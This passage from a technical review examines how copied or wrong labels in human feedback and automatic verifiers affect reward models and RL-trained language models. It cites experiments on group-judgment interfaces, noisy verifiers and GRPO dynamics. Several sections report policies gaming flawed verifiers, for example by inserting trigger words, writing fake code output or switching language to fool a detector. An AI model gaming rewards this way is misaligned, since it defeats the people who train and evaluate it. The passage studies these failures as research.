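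CLRVis redraws the map in every round, placing states by their appearance and, after the first round, also by how the reward model represents them. On Reacher, states with similar true rewards moved closer together during training, which made them easier to group. The same process could keep evasive answers next to polite refusals if the reward model has learned to treat them alike, but the experiments did not test for this.

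### Fewer pairs from each judgment

Kompatscher and colleagues let users compare groups of short video clips, because a single picture can't show whether a robot is walking or doing a backflip. Their software builds a hierarchy by merging the most similar clips into small groups and the small groups into larger ones. A user can select a group of any size from a circular chart, watch its clips next to those of a second group, and remove clips that don't belong or move them to the other group.

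For two groups of eight clips, CLRVis's all-pairs rule gives 64 labels, while Kompatscher and colleagues draw only eight. They had tried using all the pairs, but the resulting policies often got stuck in local optima, meaning behavior that no small change would improve even though much better behavior was possible. They think the extra pairs made the reward model overfit, but they report this as an observation, not a measured comparison.

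Overfitting is a plausible explanation, since InstructGPT's developers had the same problem with overlapping pairs. But policies also got stuck in the CLRVis experiments, where Zhang and colleagues suspected that the states on the map were too similar. They made the robot switch to random movements partway through each practice run so that users would see a wider range of states, but didn't reduce the number of pairs.

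Kompatscher and colleagues taught a one-legged robot called Hopper to do a double backflip with the smaller number of pairs, using 1,032 labels collected in 34 minutes. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues needed 900 separate judgments, collected in under an hour, to teach Hopper a single backflip. Neither backflip has a known true reward, so nobody can say how many of the labels were wrong.

### What the simulated users achieved

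To measure performance, Kompatscher and colleagues used six standard tasks with known rewards and ran each method five times per task. They compared three simulated users:

- The pairwise user compared two clips at a time, chosen by the software.
- The groupwise user compared two groups, also chosen by the software.
- The interactive user chose which groups to compare, covering the range from bad to good behavior evenly.

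All three received the true rewards with random noise added, so judgment errors were possible. The table gives the average final reward, with the standard deviation across runs. Higher is better, including for Reacher, where the rewards are negative.

| Task | Pairwise | Groupwise | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,221 ± 471 | 1,754 ± 851 | 2,053 ± 443 |
| HalfCheetah | 579 ± 195 | 1,372 ± 799 | 1,269 ± 1,583 |
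| Walker | 92 ± 155 | 118 ± 268 | 603 ± 642 |
| Reacher | −280 ± 110 | −239 ± 78 | −202 ± 49 |
| MountainCar | 18,059 ± 389 | 18,363 ± 263 | 18,259 ± 261 |
| GridWorld | 762 ± 85 | 712 ± 23 | 770 ± 31 |

The interactive user had a higher average reward than the pairwise user on every task. With rewards rescaled so that tasks could be combined, its average was 69 percent higher, a statistically significant difference. The groupwise user's average was 41 percent higher than the pairwise user's, but runs varied so much that this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

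The groupwise user supplied 1,209 labels on average, compared with 690 for the interactive user and 400 for the pairwise user. If the groupwise user also answered 400 questions, each answer produced only about three labels. The experiment therefore tested much milder copying than CLRVis, or than the chatbot example, in which one click could produce 5,000 labels.

### Equal numbers of labels

The groupwise user's results could have come from having three times as many labels. Kompatscher and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with the same number of labels for every user. They scaled the rewards so that the middle half of the runs falls between 0 and 1.

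| Simulated user | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.582 | 0.780 |
| Groupwise | −0.003 | 1.238 |
| Interactive | 0.920 | 0.650 |

The groupwise user now did worse than the pairwise user (p = 0.035), as expected from the effective sample size. At about three labels per judgment, 400 labels come from only about 130 judgments. If the labels after the first in each judgment added no information, the groupwise user would have had about a third as much information as the pairwise user.

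The result doesn't measure the harm from copied errors, because copied labels contain fewer independent judgments even when they are all correct. That redundancy is also the more likely explanation for the result. In the main simulation, Kompatscher and colleagues found slightly fewer mistakes in group comparisons than in pairwise ones. If that was also true with equal numbers of labels, the groupwise user did worse despite making fewer mistakes. To isolate the effect of copied errors, an experimenter would have to keep the judgments fixed and change only how many were wrong, or which clusters the wrong ones affected.

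Choosing the right groups to compare more than made up for the redundancy. The interactive user did significantly better than the groupwise user and probably better than the pairwise user (p = 0.078), even though its labels also came from group judgments. Kompatscher and colleagues show why the choice matters with the example of teaching a robot to walk. Early in training, the clearest difference is between robots that are standing and robots that have fallen over. If the user makes only that comparison, the robot learns to stand still. The user also needs to say that crawling forward is better than lying still. Without that second comparison, every label would be correct but the robot would learn the wrong behavior, much as a reward model can learn to favor gentle wording from a correct preference for polite refusals.

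However, the interactive user chose groups by their true average rewards, which a real rater can only estimate by watching. The 0.920 is therefore what a rater with an accurate overview could achieve.

### Ten experts and their mistakes

Kompatscher and colleagues then had ten people who worked with reinforcement learning train Hopper to move to the right. Each person gave feedback for 21 minutes with a pairwise interface and 21 minutes with the group interface, in varying order. The researchers told them to follow the software's suggestions about two-thirds of the time when using the group interface.

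All but one of the experts produced more labels with the group interface, and the average number of labels was 87 percent higher. Judged by the true reward, 10.8 percent of the labels from the group interface were wrong, compared with 12.8 percent from the pairwise interface. The number of wrong labels probably still rose, because for every 100 labels from the pairwise interface, about 13 of them wrong, the group interface produced about 187, about 20 of them wrong. The number of correct labels rose from about 87 to 167.

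Judging uniform groups can be more accurate because chance misperceptions of single clips tend to cancel out. If a rater gets 12.8 percent of single pairs wrong through such misperceptions, the error rate should fall to about 5 percent for groups of two and 1 percent for groups of four.

The experts' error rate fell by only two percentage points, and with ten participants even that could be chance. One possible reason for the small gain is that watching more clips doesn't correct a systematic error, such as misunderstanding the goal. Another is that the 10.8 percent counts wrong labels, not wrong judgments, so it includes pairs labeled in the wrong order even though the expert preferred the better group. If the experts misjudged only 1 percent of the groups, reversed pairs in about 10 percent of cases would account for the rest. The published figures don't separate the two kinds of error.

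Robots trained through the group interface earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for the pairwise interface, and did better in seven of the ten sessions. Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim statistical significance for this difference because the sample was small. The experts rated the group interface as more efficient and more useful, but harder to use. One expert imagined that mistakes would be quite harmful in the pairwise interface, although a mistake there affects only one label.

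### How good the clusters were

Purity applies to labels that are either right or wrong, but robot rewards are continuous, so Kompatscher and colleagues measured cluster quality by how much the true reward varied within each cluster. In ten test cases, the reward varied significantly less within clusters from the hierarchy than within clusters formed on a two-dimensional map, whether the map was made with t-SNE (the method CLRVis uses) or principal component analysis. Reducing the data to two dimensions discards some differences between clips, so clips that look close on the map may not be similar.

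This comparison doesn't show that CLRVis's own clusters were worse, because CLRVis draws its map from pictures and the reward model's representations, whereas Kompatscher and colleagues used joint positions and movements. They didn't train policies on clusters from each method, so the effect of the lower variance on the final robot is unknown.

The software also took cluster quality into account when it suggested groups. It trained three reward models from different starting points and measured how much their predictions disagreed. It then gave each pair of groups a score, which is essentially

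score = disagreement between the groups / (size ratio × disagreement within the groups),

where the size ratio is the size of the larger group divided by that of the smaller. If disagreement is 0.6 between two groups and 0.1 within them, the score is 6 for groups of equal size. It drops to 1.5 if one group has eight clips and the other has two. The rule favors uniform groups of similar size whose relative quality is uncertain.

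However, if all three models have learned the same mistake, a mixed group such as cluster A can look uniform.

Simulated users also skipped comparisons when the rewards of the two groups overlapped substantially, which prevents many reversed pairs but leaves fewer judgments about small differences. If rewards are normally distributed and a user skips every comparison in which the group averages are less than two standard deviations apart, no more than about 8 percent of the pairs in any remaining comparison will be reversed. The interactive user skipped more comparisons than the groupwise user because it often chose groups of similar quality, but it still trained better robots.

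In the simulation, the software suggested groups of at most eight clips because Kompatscher and colleagues thought larger groups would be hard for a person to compare. A small group also lets the rater watch every clip and remove any that don't belong. The researchers don't report how often the experts removed clips or how many wrong labels this prevented. Neither direct test varied the purity or size of the clusters while keeping everything else the same, so the experiments don't show how mixed a cluster can be before copying one label to all its members does more harm than good.

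### Using a group judgment without copying it

Two other experiments collected judgments about groups but didn't copy them to the members. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) trained a robot to find objects in simulated houses. Its behavior depends on the weights given to five goals, such as speed, safety and exploring the house. To find the weights that suit a user, the user compares two groups of routes, each produced with different weights, and picks the better group. Each choice rules out some of the possible weights.

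Hwang and colleagues collected judgments from real people for five scenarios, such as searching quietly at midnight. They compared the resulting weights with weights chosen by experts, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. They also showed people the robot's routes and recorded how often people preferred the route meant for the scenario over a route meant for a different one.

| Routes in each group | Judgments | Routes shown | Similarity to expert weights | Preferred route |
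|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pairwise) | 50 | 100 | 0.36 | 55% |
| 2 | 25 | 100 | 0.94 | 65% |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 0.86 | 59% |

Users saw 100 routes in every case, but the group methods needed far fewer judgments than pairwise comparison, which took 500 to reach a similarity of 0.90. Grouping may not explain the whole difference, because the software also calculated the weights differently. It used group judgments to exclude some weights before looking for the best fit, but fitted pairwise judgments directly with the Bradley–Terry model.

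A theorem in the same paper gives conditions under which a user is unlikely to prefer the wrong group. The user compares the groups one pair of routes at a time and prefers a group only if it wins at least two-thirds of the pairs. In the paper's example, five pairs are enough to keep the chance of preferring the wrong group below 5 percent. The example's assumptions imply that the user judges each pair correctly at least 67 percent of the time. At exactly that rate, the wrong group wins at least four of the five pairs about 4 percent of the time, and the right group does so about 46 percent of the time. In the remaining half of cases, neither group wins enough pairs to be preferred. The proof assumes that the user's mistakes are independent, so it does not cover a rater who consistently favors the wrong kind of route.

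*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of simulated feedback on ten control tasks. For two of these kinds, an algorithm divided the robot's states and actions into 10,000 clusters. The reward model then learned either from each cluster's average state, action and reward, or from comparisons between these averages. The averages replaced the clusters' individual members, so each cluster counted as one item regardless of its size.

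These two kinds of feedback generally gave the best results. Metz and colleagues also tested reward models with added noise. In the two tasks they describe in detail, the models trained on cluster averages stayed closer to the true reward than those trained on ratings or pairwise comparisons.

The simulation supplied the exact average reward of each cluster, but people struggled to provide such numbers when Zhang and colleagues asked for them. The simulated noise was random, and its size depended on the range of the clusters' rewards, so it may have been milder than a person's mistakes. The average of several similar robot positions is usually another plausible position, but there is no obvious way to average 100 written replies. A developer could average their vectors or scores instead.

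### Language models

No published experiment seems to have asked people to judge whole clusters of a language model's replies and then trained a reward model on the copied labels. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) compares six interfaces for collecting feedback. Only two use group judgments: CLRVis and the one by Kompatscher and colleagues, including Shi. The three for language models ask people to choose between two replies or to rank several. The list is not meant to be complete, but it shows how little work on group judgments has involved text.

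The label propagation study by Galatolo and Beloucif comes closest to an experiment in which people judge whole groups, although people in it judged one pair at a time. When the researchers averaged a model's internal activations over both the prompt and the reply, instead of the reply alone, chosen and rejected replies no longer formed distinguishable clusters. A developer who clusters whole conversations may therefore group them by question, with good and bad replies mixed together.

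How well the vectors separate chosen replies from rejected ones also depends on how the model that supplies them was trained. Galatolo and Beloucif studied the preferences of people from different countries and age groups. In a model trained only to predict text, the vectors of the replies these people chose had a different center from the vectors of those they rejected. After the same model went through standard alignment training, this separation was much weaker or had disappeared. On more conventional preference datasets, alignment training increased the separation. Clusters made from a finished chatbot's vectors could therefore be fairly pure for a rater who shares the preferences it was trained on, but mixed for one who doesn't.

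Scale is another obstacle. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 200 clips per round and doubt that their chart would work for a language model's much larger range of behaviors. A rater can watch eight short clips side by side in a few seconds, but reading eight long replies takes several minutes, so raters will be tempted to read two or three per cluster and assume that the others are similar.

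## Experiments in which a policy trains on wrong rewards

The closest evidence on how wrong labels affect a policy comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a language model attempts math or programming problems, and a verifier (a program or another model) gives each output a reward. Researchers can corrupt the verifier on purpose and then grade the trained policy against the correct answers.

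A verifier can reward a wrong output (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Reward models trained on human labels make both mistakes and also score outputs automatically while the policy changes, so they have much the same problem.

### How a rollout group produces a learning signal

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. For each prompt, the policy writes several outputs, called a rollout group, and the verifier scores them. A rollout group differs from a cluster, whose members resemble one another and may answer different prompts.

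GRPO compares each output with the rest of its group. If output i has reward rᵢ, its group-relative advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and outputs with negative advantages less likely. If two of eight outputs get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each of the two rewarded outputs then has an advantage of 1.73, and each of the other six has an advantage of −0.58.

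If all the rewards in a group are identical, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The group then gives no learning signal, whether its outputs are all right, all wrong or all misjudged. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026), a small language model answered only 0.08 percent of grade-school math problems correctly when the prompt contained no examples. At that rate, a group of eight has a 99.4 percent chance of containing no right answer, and only about 40 of 6,400 groups would give a signal. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy to 18 percent, enough for 80 percent of groups to give one.

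An error shared by a whole rollout group can therefore be harmless. If a reward model overrates evasive answers, the error has little effect in a group of eight equally evasive answers. It does harm in mixed groups, where evasive answers get positive advantages and blunt refusals get negative ones.

### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a simple rule for random errors. Let TPR be the true-positive rate, the share of right outputs that the verifier accepts, and FPR the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. These are also the average rewards of right and wrong outputs. Subtracting the group mean doesn't change the gap between them, and dividing by the standard deviation σ gives

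average advantage of right outputs − average advantage of wrong outputs = (TPR − FPR) / σ.

The numerator is called Youden's index, J. If b is the probability that the policy produces a wrong output, then in Rad and colleagues' model b changes at a rate proportional to

−(J / σ) × b²(1 − b)².

When J is positive, training gradually eliminates wrong outputs. When J is zero, training doesn't push the policy in either direction, and when J is negative, wrong outputs replace right ones. A verifier that accepts 70 percent of right outputs and 20 percent of wrong ones has J = 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with this verifier takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one but reaches the same result. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code, and its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

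In practice, developers stop training before the slower runs catch up. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that at J = 0.3 the policy in this experiment scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for correct rewards.

Ordinary RLHF penalizes a policy for drifting from the original model, and with this penalty the error rate also affects the final policy, however long it trains. If a verifier flips 20 percent of its rewards at random, the average reward gap between right and wrong outputs shrinks from 1 to 0.6. Under the earlier formula for the optimal policy with β = 0.5, correct rewards multiply the odds of a right answer by exp(2), about 7.4, while the noisy rewards multiply them by exp(1.2), about 3.3. A policy that starts out right 20 percent of the time therefore ends at 65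 percent with correct rewards and 45 percent with noisy ones.

Moderate random noise can still do very little harm. In Hou's experiment, flipping 10 percent of the verifier's verdicts preserved 91 percent of the improvement from training in one run and 106 percent in another. On a different set of questions, flipping 30 percent preserved 61 and 83 percent. When Hou instead used the verifier with 10 percent flips to pick the best of 32 answers, only 57 percent of the possible improvement remained. Training averages many verdicts, while picking the best answer depends on the few with the highest scores.

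Rad and colleagues' rule uses one false-positive rate for all wrong outputs, so it can mislead when the errors fall on one kind of output. Suppose a verifier repeats the copied labels from the chatbot example, accepting everything in cluster A and nothing in cluster B. If only polite refusals count as right, its false-positive rate is the 29 percent found earlier, so J is 0.71 and the rule predicts that wrong replies will disappear. The blunt refusals do disappear, but evasive answers earn the same reward as polite refusals, so under the formula for the optimal policy there is still one evasive answer for every four polite refusals. The verifier now accepts every remaining wrong reply, so J has fallen to zero and learning stops with a fifth of the replies wrong. Rad and colleagues allow for such drift in the error rates, and note that their equation gives only the direction of learning at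 each moment.

### Flipping a whole rollout group

Random errors can also be correlated. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests. An output's reward was the share of tests it passed. During training, they randomly flipped test results between pass and fail, either one at a time or in larger blocks. The table shows the final reward on 90 other problems, graded with the correct test results, when the training flip rate was 10 percent.

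| What each flip changed | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | GLM4, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every result in the rollout group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results across the group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All of one output's results | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| A single result | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Flipping whole groups did less harm than flipping single outputs, but most settings had only one or two training runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Qwen3's reward late in training was 0.890 without noise. With whole-group flips, it was 0.884 at a 20 percent flip rate, 0.870 at 30 percent, 0.806 at 40 percent and 0.355 at 50 percent. The confidence interval at 20 percent includes a loss of up to 2.9 percentage points.

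The algebra of the advantage explains why a policy can learn despite whole-group flips. A full flip changes each reward r to 1 − r and the group mean m to 1 − m. An output's distance from the mean changes from r − m to

(1 − r) − (1 − m) = −(r − m).

The standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage A becomes −A. If a flip happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

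At a 10 percent flip rate, the average learning signal still points the right way and has 80 percent of its normal strength. At 50 percent it vanishes. (Outputs without any code received a fixed penalty that the flips didn't touch, so even at 50 percent the policy could learn to produce code.)

Flips of single outputs can also create differences where none exist. Suppose all eight outputs in a group are wrong. A full flip gives them all a reward of 1, so the advantages remain zero. If only one reward flips, that output gets an advantage of 2.6 and the others get −0.4, even though all eight are wrong. At a 10 percent flip rate, some but not all of the rewards flip in 57 percent of such groups. The false signals cancel out on average, since every output is equally likely to receive them, but they make each update noisier. This may explain the results in the table, although Plesner and colleagues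 caution that the algebra alone doesn't prove which kind of noise leads to a better policy.

The software drew new flips each time a problem came up, so these results don't show that a lasting mistake about a cluster would be harmless. In about 260 steps with 48 problems each, the policy sees each of the 374 problems about 33 times. At a 10 percent flip rate, the chance that a given problem's rewards are flipped in most of those 33 appearances is about two in a billion. If the errors were permanent, a tenth of the problems would have reversed rewards all 33 times. An error in a copied cluster label is permanent in the same way, and it may affect replies to many prompts at once. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments don't cover persistent blind spots.

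They did, however, try replacing the tests with language models as judges, which predicted whether the code would pass. The judges' errors could depend on the code. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's reward under the correct tests peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's own scores rose. There was only one run with each judge, so the cause of the decline is uncertain.

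### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Hou also trained a policy with a verifier that checked only the format of an answer. Unlike a random flip, this error rewarded a behavior the policy could learn, and the policy learned to use the right format 97 percent of the time. Its accuracy improved only 30 percent as much as normal in one run and 16 percent as much in the other.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such systematic errors one at a time. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The verifier was correct except for one deliberate flaw, such as accepting any output that contained the word "Certainly." The table gives the percentage of new problems that each policy answered correctly on one attempt.

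| Verifier's flaw | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo3, 7 billion parameters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 | |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula mark | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
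| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

A delayed policy improves more slowly but ends near the level it would have reached with correct rewards. A policy that plateaus stops improving too early, and one that collapses gets worse at the real task. Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model.

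Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, because the policy could find another way to get correct answers accepted. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3 added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. The policy has no such workaround if a verifier rejects every answer in a subject area, since all the rewards there are zero and the policy learns nothing from that area.

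The plateau for nearly right answers occurred because the rewards became identical. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly all wrong outputs, so almost every output in every group earned a reward of 1. The policy was still making mistakes but no longer received a signal to correct them.

The two word triggers had different effects because they encouraged different behavior. With "Certainly," the policy put the word before arithmetic that was mostly correct. With "python," it wrote text that looked like code and made up the output. Right answers still earned the full reward in both cases, but a policy that gets a fifth of its sums right can't produce right answers at will, while it can easily learn to write Python-like text every time.

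Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger. They calculate every output's advantage under a perfect verifier, then average it over the outputs that contain the trigger. A negative value means that outputs with the trigger tend to be worse than others. They trained OLMo3 separately with about 60 three-word triggers, including these four:

| Trigger | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final share correct |
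|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. With the trigger "reason step by," the policy kept repeating the prompt and never gave an answer. Rarer triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before the policy learned to exploit them, so "let me verify" did almost no damage. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, whether common or rare, because the policy learned them along with correct behavior.

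The verifier's initial error rate therefore didn't predict the outcome. That rate depends on how often the untrained policy happens to make mistakes that the verifier accepts, and training can make those mistakes far more common. In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of nearly right answers that the verifier accepted, keeping only those above or only those below the right answer. This lowered the initial error rate but led to worse policies, perhaps because the verifier now consistently rewarded errors in one direction.

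How reliably a trigger works also matters. When "python" earned a false reward only 80 percent of the time, neither policy collapsed completely, and Qwen3 began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50 percent, the policies stopped exploiting the trigger and learned almost normally. This is likely because a right answer always earned the reward, so once a policy could solve most of the problems, solving them earned more reward than using the trigger.

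In the chatbot example, evasive answers make up 13 percent of the replies and are worse than average, the combination that led to collapse. But a policy can write a polite refusal as easily as an evasive answer, so giving both the same score would more likely produce a plateau. Collapse is a greater risk when a good reply is hard to write, as with a difficult medical question, because evasion is then a much easier way to earn the reward.

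### Wrong labels that match the policy's own mistakes

A verifier can also work perfectly but compare outputs with a wrong answer key. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter math model on keys that contained the model's own wrong answers. Earlier studies had reported that models learned surprisingly well from such data. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16 percent of the supposedly wrong answers in one of those datasets were correct, and removed those correct answers.

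With 10 percent of the remaining keys wrong, average accuracy on math tests was 1.5 points lower than with correct keys. With all of them wrong, accuracy was 9.8 points lower, but the average reward during training was 149 percent higher because the model already tended to give these wrong answers. After this training, the model's first attempts were still slightly better than before, but it solved fewer problems than before when it could make several attempts at each.

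Replacing the keys with random whole numbers did even more harm, leaving the model 7 to 28 points below its starting accuracy, so the effect of random labels is not always mild. Each problem kept the same wrong number throughout training, so a right answer never earned a reward, and J was zero or negative on every problem. By Rad and colleagues' rule, the model trained on its own mistakes should also have got worse. It may have avoided this by learning to format its answers correctly, since a model rewarded only for correct formatting did at least as well.

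Zhu and Kang also tested natural human mistakes. They took 600 examples from a dataset in which people had translated questions into database queries, and found and corrected errors in 372 of them. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones. People had labeled these examples one at a time, so the result measures the harm from lasting human errors when no label is copied to other examples.

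### When the policy supplies its own labels

In majority-vote training, the policy answers each question several times, and software treats the policy's most common answer as correct. That one label determines the reward for every output in the rollout group, and no person checks it.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that this procedure strengthens whichever answer is most common at the start. If a share s of the outputs give that answer, the optimal policy for the next round gives it with probability

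s × exp(1/β) / (s × exp(1/β) + 1 − s).

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40 percent rises to 64, 83 and then 93 percent over three rounds. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way on about 17,000 math problems. At first it improved as much as a model trained on correct answers. Later, its measured reward kept rising while its accuracy on test problems fell. The rewards also became less accurate. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within about 260 steps. Even with the most stable settings, the policy collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

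Rewards can start out much more accurate than the labels behind them. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, only 37 percent of the majority answers used as labels were correct at the start, but 92 percent of the rewards were. Suppose the majority answer is wrong, but only 20 percent of the outputs give it and nearly all the others give different wrong answers. The verifier then correctly rejects most of the outputs. As training makes the majority answer more common, the verifier wrongly rewards a growing share of the outputs, and eventually all of them. An audit of the first rewards would miss most of this problem.

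Training on more problems can make collapse more likely. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites an earlier finding that training was stable with up to 128 problems but not with 512 or more. It attributes the difference to a change that updates on many problems all make to the model. Removing this shared change from the updates prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. Copied labels might cause a similar effect, because one cluster judgment produces thousands of comparisons that all push a reward model in the same direction.

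But rewarding wrong answers can also improve a policy's answers to other problems. He et al. trained a model on single problems, using its own confidence as the reward. On six of these problems, the most rewarded output was usually wrong. The training still corrected the model's answers to two other problems, probably because it made the model more confident in general and its preferred answers to those two were right.

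### From verifiers to reward models

A trained reward model always gives the same reply to the same prompt the same score, so its errors last until someone retrains it. If raters' random mistakes have only shrunk the gaps between scores, the policy learns more slowly or stays closer to its original behavior. If a misjudged cluster has made worse replies score higher than better ones, that error affects training whenever the policy produces a similar reply.

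False negatives probably also do more harm in preference data than in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, because every comparison raises one reply and lowers another. If a rater mistakenly prefers blunt refusals to polite ones, the reward model learns to penalize polite refusals and reward blunt ones. The policy is then rewarded for the worse behavior instead of having to find another good one, as Qwen3 did by switching to Chinese.

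Reward models also give scores on a continuous scale, which could make a plateau less stable. A verifier that gives only 0 or 1 provides no training signal once every output earns a 1. With a reward model, small differences in score can still change the policy. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so two replies with scores of 2.01 and 2.00 get advantages of +1 and −1, just as they would with scores of 3 and 0. A policy that already gives evasive answers might therefore keep moving toward whichever evasive wording scores highest. The penalty for drifting from the original model limits this movement but doesn't correct its direction.

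None of the verifier experiments measures how large these effects would be for a chatbot. Zhu and Kang note that they studied only tasks with definite answers, and Egashira and colleagues chose a simple arithmetic task so they could control every error.

### What makes an error compound

Three properties make an error likely to grow during training. It lasts, so later rewards don't cancel it. It depends on a feature the policy can reproduce, so the policy can earn the false reward more and more often. And it rewards wrong behavior, rather than only withholding reward from some right behavior. Plesner and colleagues' flips lacked the first two properties, and Egashira and colleagues' "python" trigger had all three. The evasive answers in cluster A also have all three if the reward model has learned to score them highly.

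Other studies in Gupta and Joshi's review mostly fit this account. In one, a policy trained with a language-model judge that accepted stock opening phrases, and 94 percent of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, researchers planted eight biases in judges, and policies learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps. A third study used programming tests that accepted some wrong code. These errors were lasting and rewarded wrong code, but the policy didn't learn to trigger them more often in 800 steps. They inflated its training reward by about 8 points, while its accuracy on other problems hardly changed.

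Errors can still harm training without having all three properties. Wrong answer keys reduced accuracy in Zhu and Kang's experiments, although no single trick would have earned the false reward on every problem. Random errors lowered final accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points in a study that fixed the amount of training and penalized drift. In another study, a Qwen model reached 72 percent on a math test when the rewards for 40 percent of questions were flipped, compared with 76 percent without flips, but a Llama model collapsed when 30 percent were flipped.

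The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. One Qwen math model improved by 21 points on a standard test when trained with completely random rewards, compared with 29 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or not at all with random rewards. Some researchers suspect that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Zhu and Kang used the same model, but they also tested it on newer problems and found similar harm when they trained other models on the database task.

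## What working systems show

Errors also arise without anyone planting them. Researchers have measured how often the mistakes of automatic verifiers and judges coincide. Records from a social media company and the public protein databases show what happened after software copied one human decision to many items.

### Eight answers to the same problem

Xin had a small Qwen model answer math problems eight times each, which produced 24,998 complete rollout groups. Four rule-based verifiers compared the answers with reference answers. The strictest accepted only an exact match, while the most lenient also accepted equivalent forms, such as a decimal in place of a percentage. The errors had an intraclass correlation of 0.53 (95 percent confidence interval 0.50 to 0.56). Eight verdicts therefore counted as 1.7 independent ones under the formula for effective sample size.

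The correlation depended on how the answer was written.

| Form of the answer | Rollout groups | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| With a unit in words | 2,444 | 0.00 |
| With a percent or degree sign | 109 | 0.00 |
| With a stray space at the end | 1,723 | 0.09 |
| Small number | 8,648 | 0.38 |
| Fraction | 3,826 | 0.47 |
| Other symbolic expression | 7,550 | 0.59 |
| Large number | 243 | 0.66 |
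| Interval or list of coordinates | 147 | 0.66 |
| Square root | 270 | 0.69 |

The correlation was near zero where a verifier only had to ignore some formatting, and mostly much higher where it had to interpret the mathematics. In an earlier audit, Xin found that spaces and punctuation caused most wrong rejections. The most common errors were therefore not the most concentrated, so a developer who fixes the most common errors first may leave the concentrated ones until last.

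Problem difficulty could produce much of this correlation even if a verifier's errors on any one problem were independent. Suppose the verifier errs on 14 percent of answers to half the problems and on 86 percent of answers to the other half. The correlation is then the variance of the error rate across problems divided by the total variance, which is 0.36² / 0.25, or about 0.52. Xin acknowledges this and notes that sorting the groups by answer form removes only part of the effect. If a cluster's members answer many different prompts, they would share an answer form but not the difficulty of a single problem, so the correlation between their errors might be below 0.53.

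The errors may also have been miscounted. Xin calculated them from the verdicts and the reference answers, without using the human labels collected for another part of the study. The paper doesn't explain how this distinguishes a wrongly rejected answer from one that was wrong. If the count includes some correct rejections, the correlation partly reflects how often the model failed the same problem eight times.

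Under the most lenient verifier, 65 percent of groups gave no learning signal because all eight rewards were identical. That figure would be 9 percent if each answer had an independent 26 percent chance of being accepted. Replacing one rule-based verifier with another reversed the sign of at least one advantage in no more than 0.83 percent of groups. Xin suggests that dependent errors may mostly make whole groups uniformly right or wrong, which would waste training time without pushing the policy in the wrong direction. But differences in difficulty would also make groups uniform, and the four verifiers may share mistakes that comparing them can't reveal.

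Estimates like these also need a lot of data. For large numbers, the correlation was zero after 29 groups and 0.66 after 243. A developer who checks a few clusters and finds no correlation therefore has little evidence that none exists.

### Nine judges and one question

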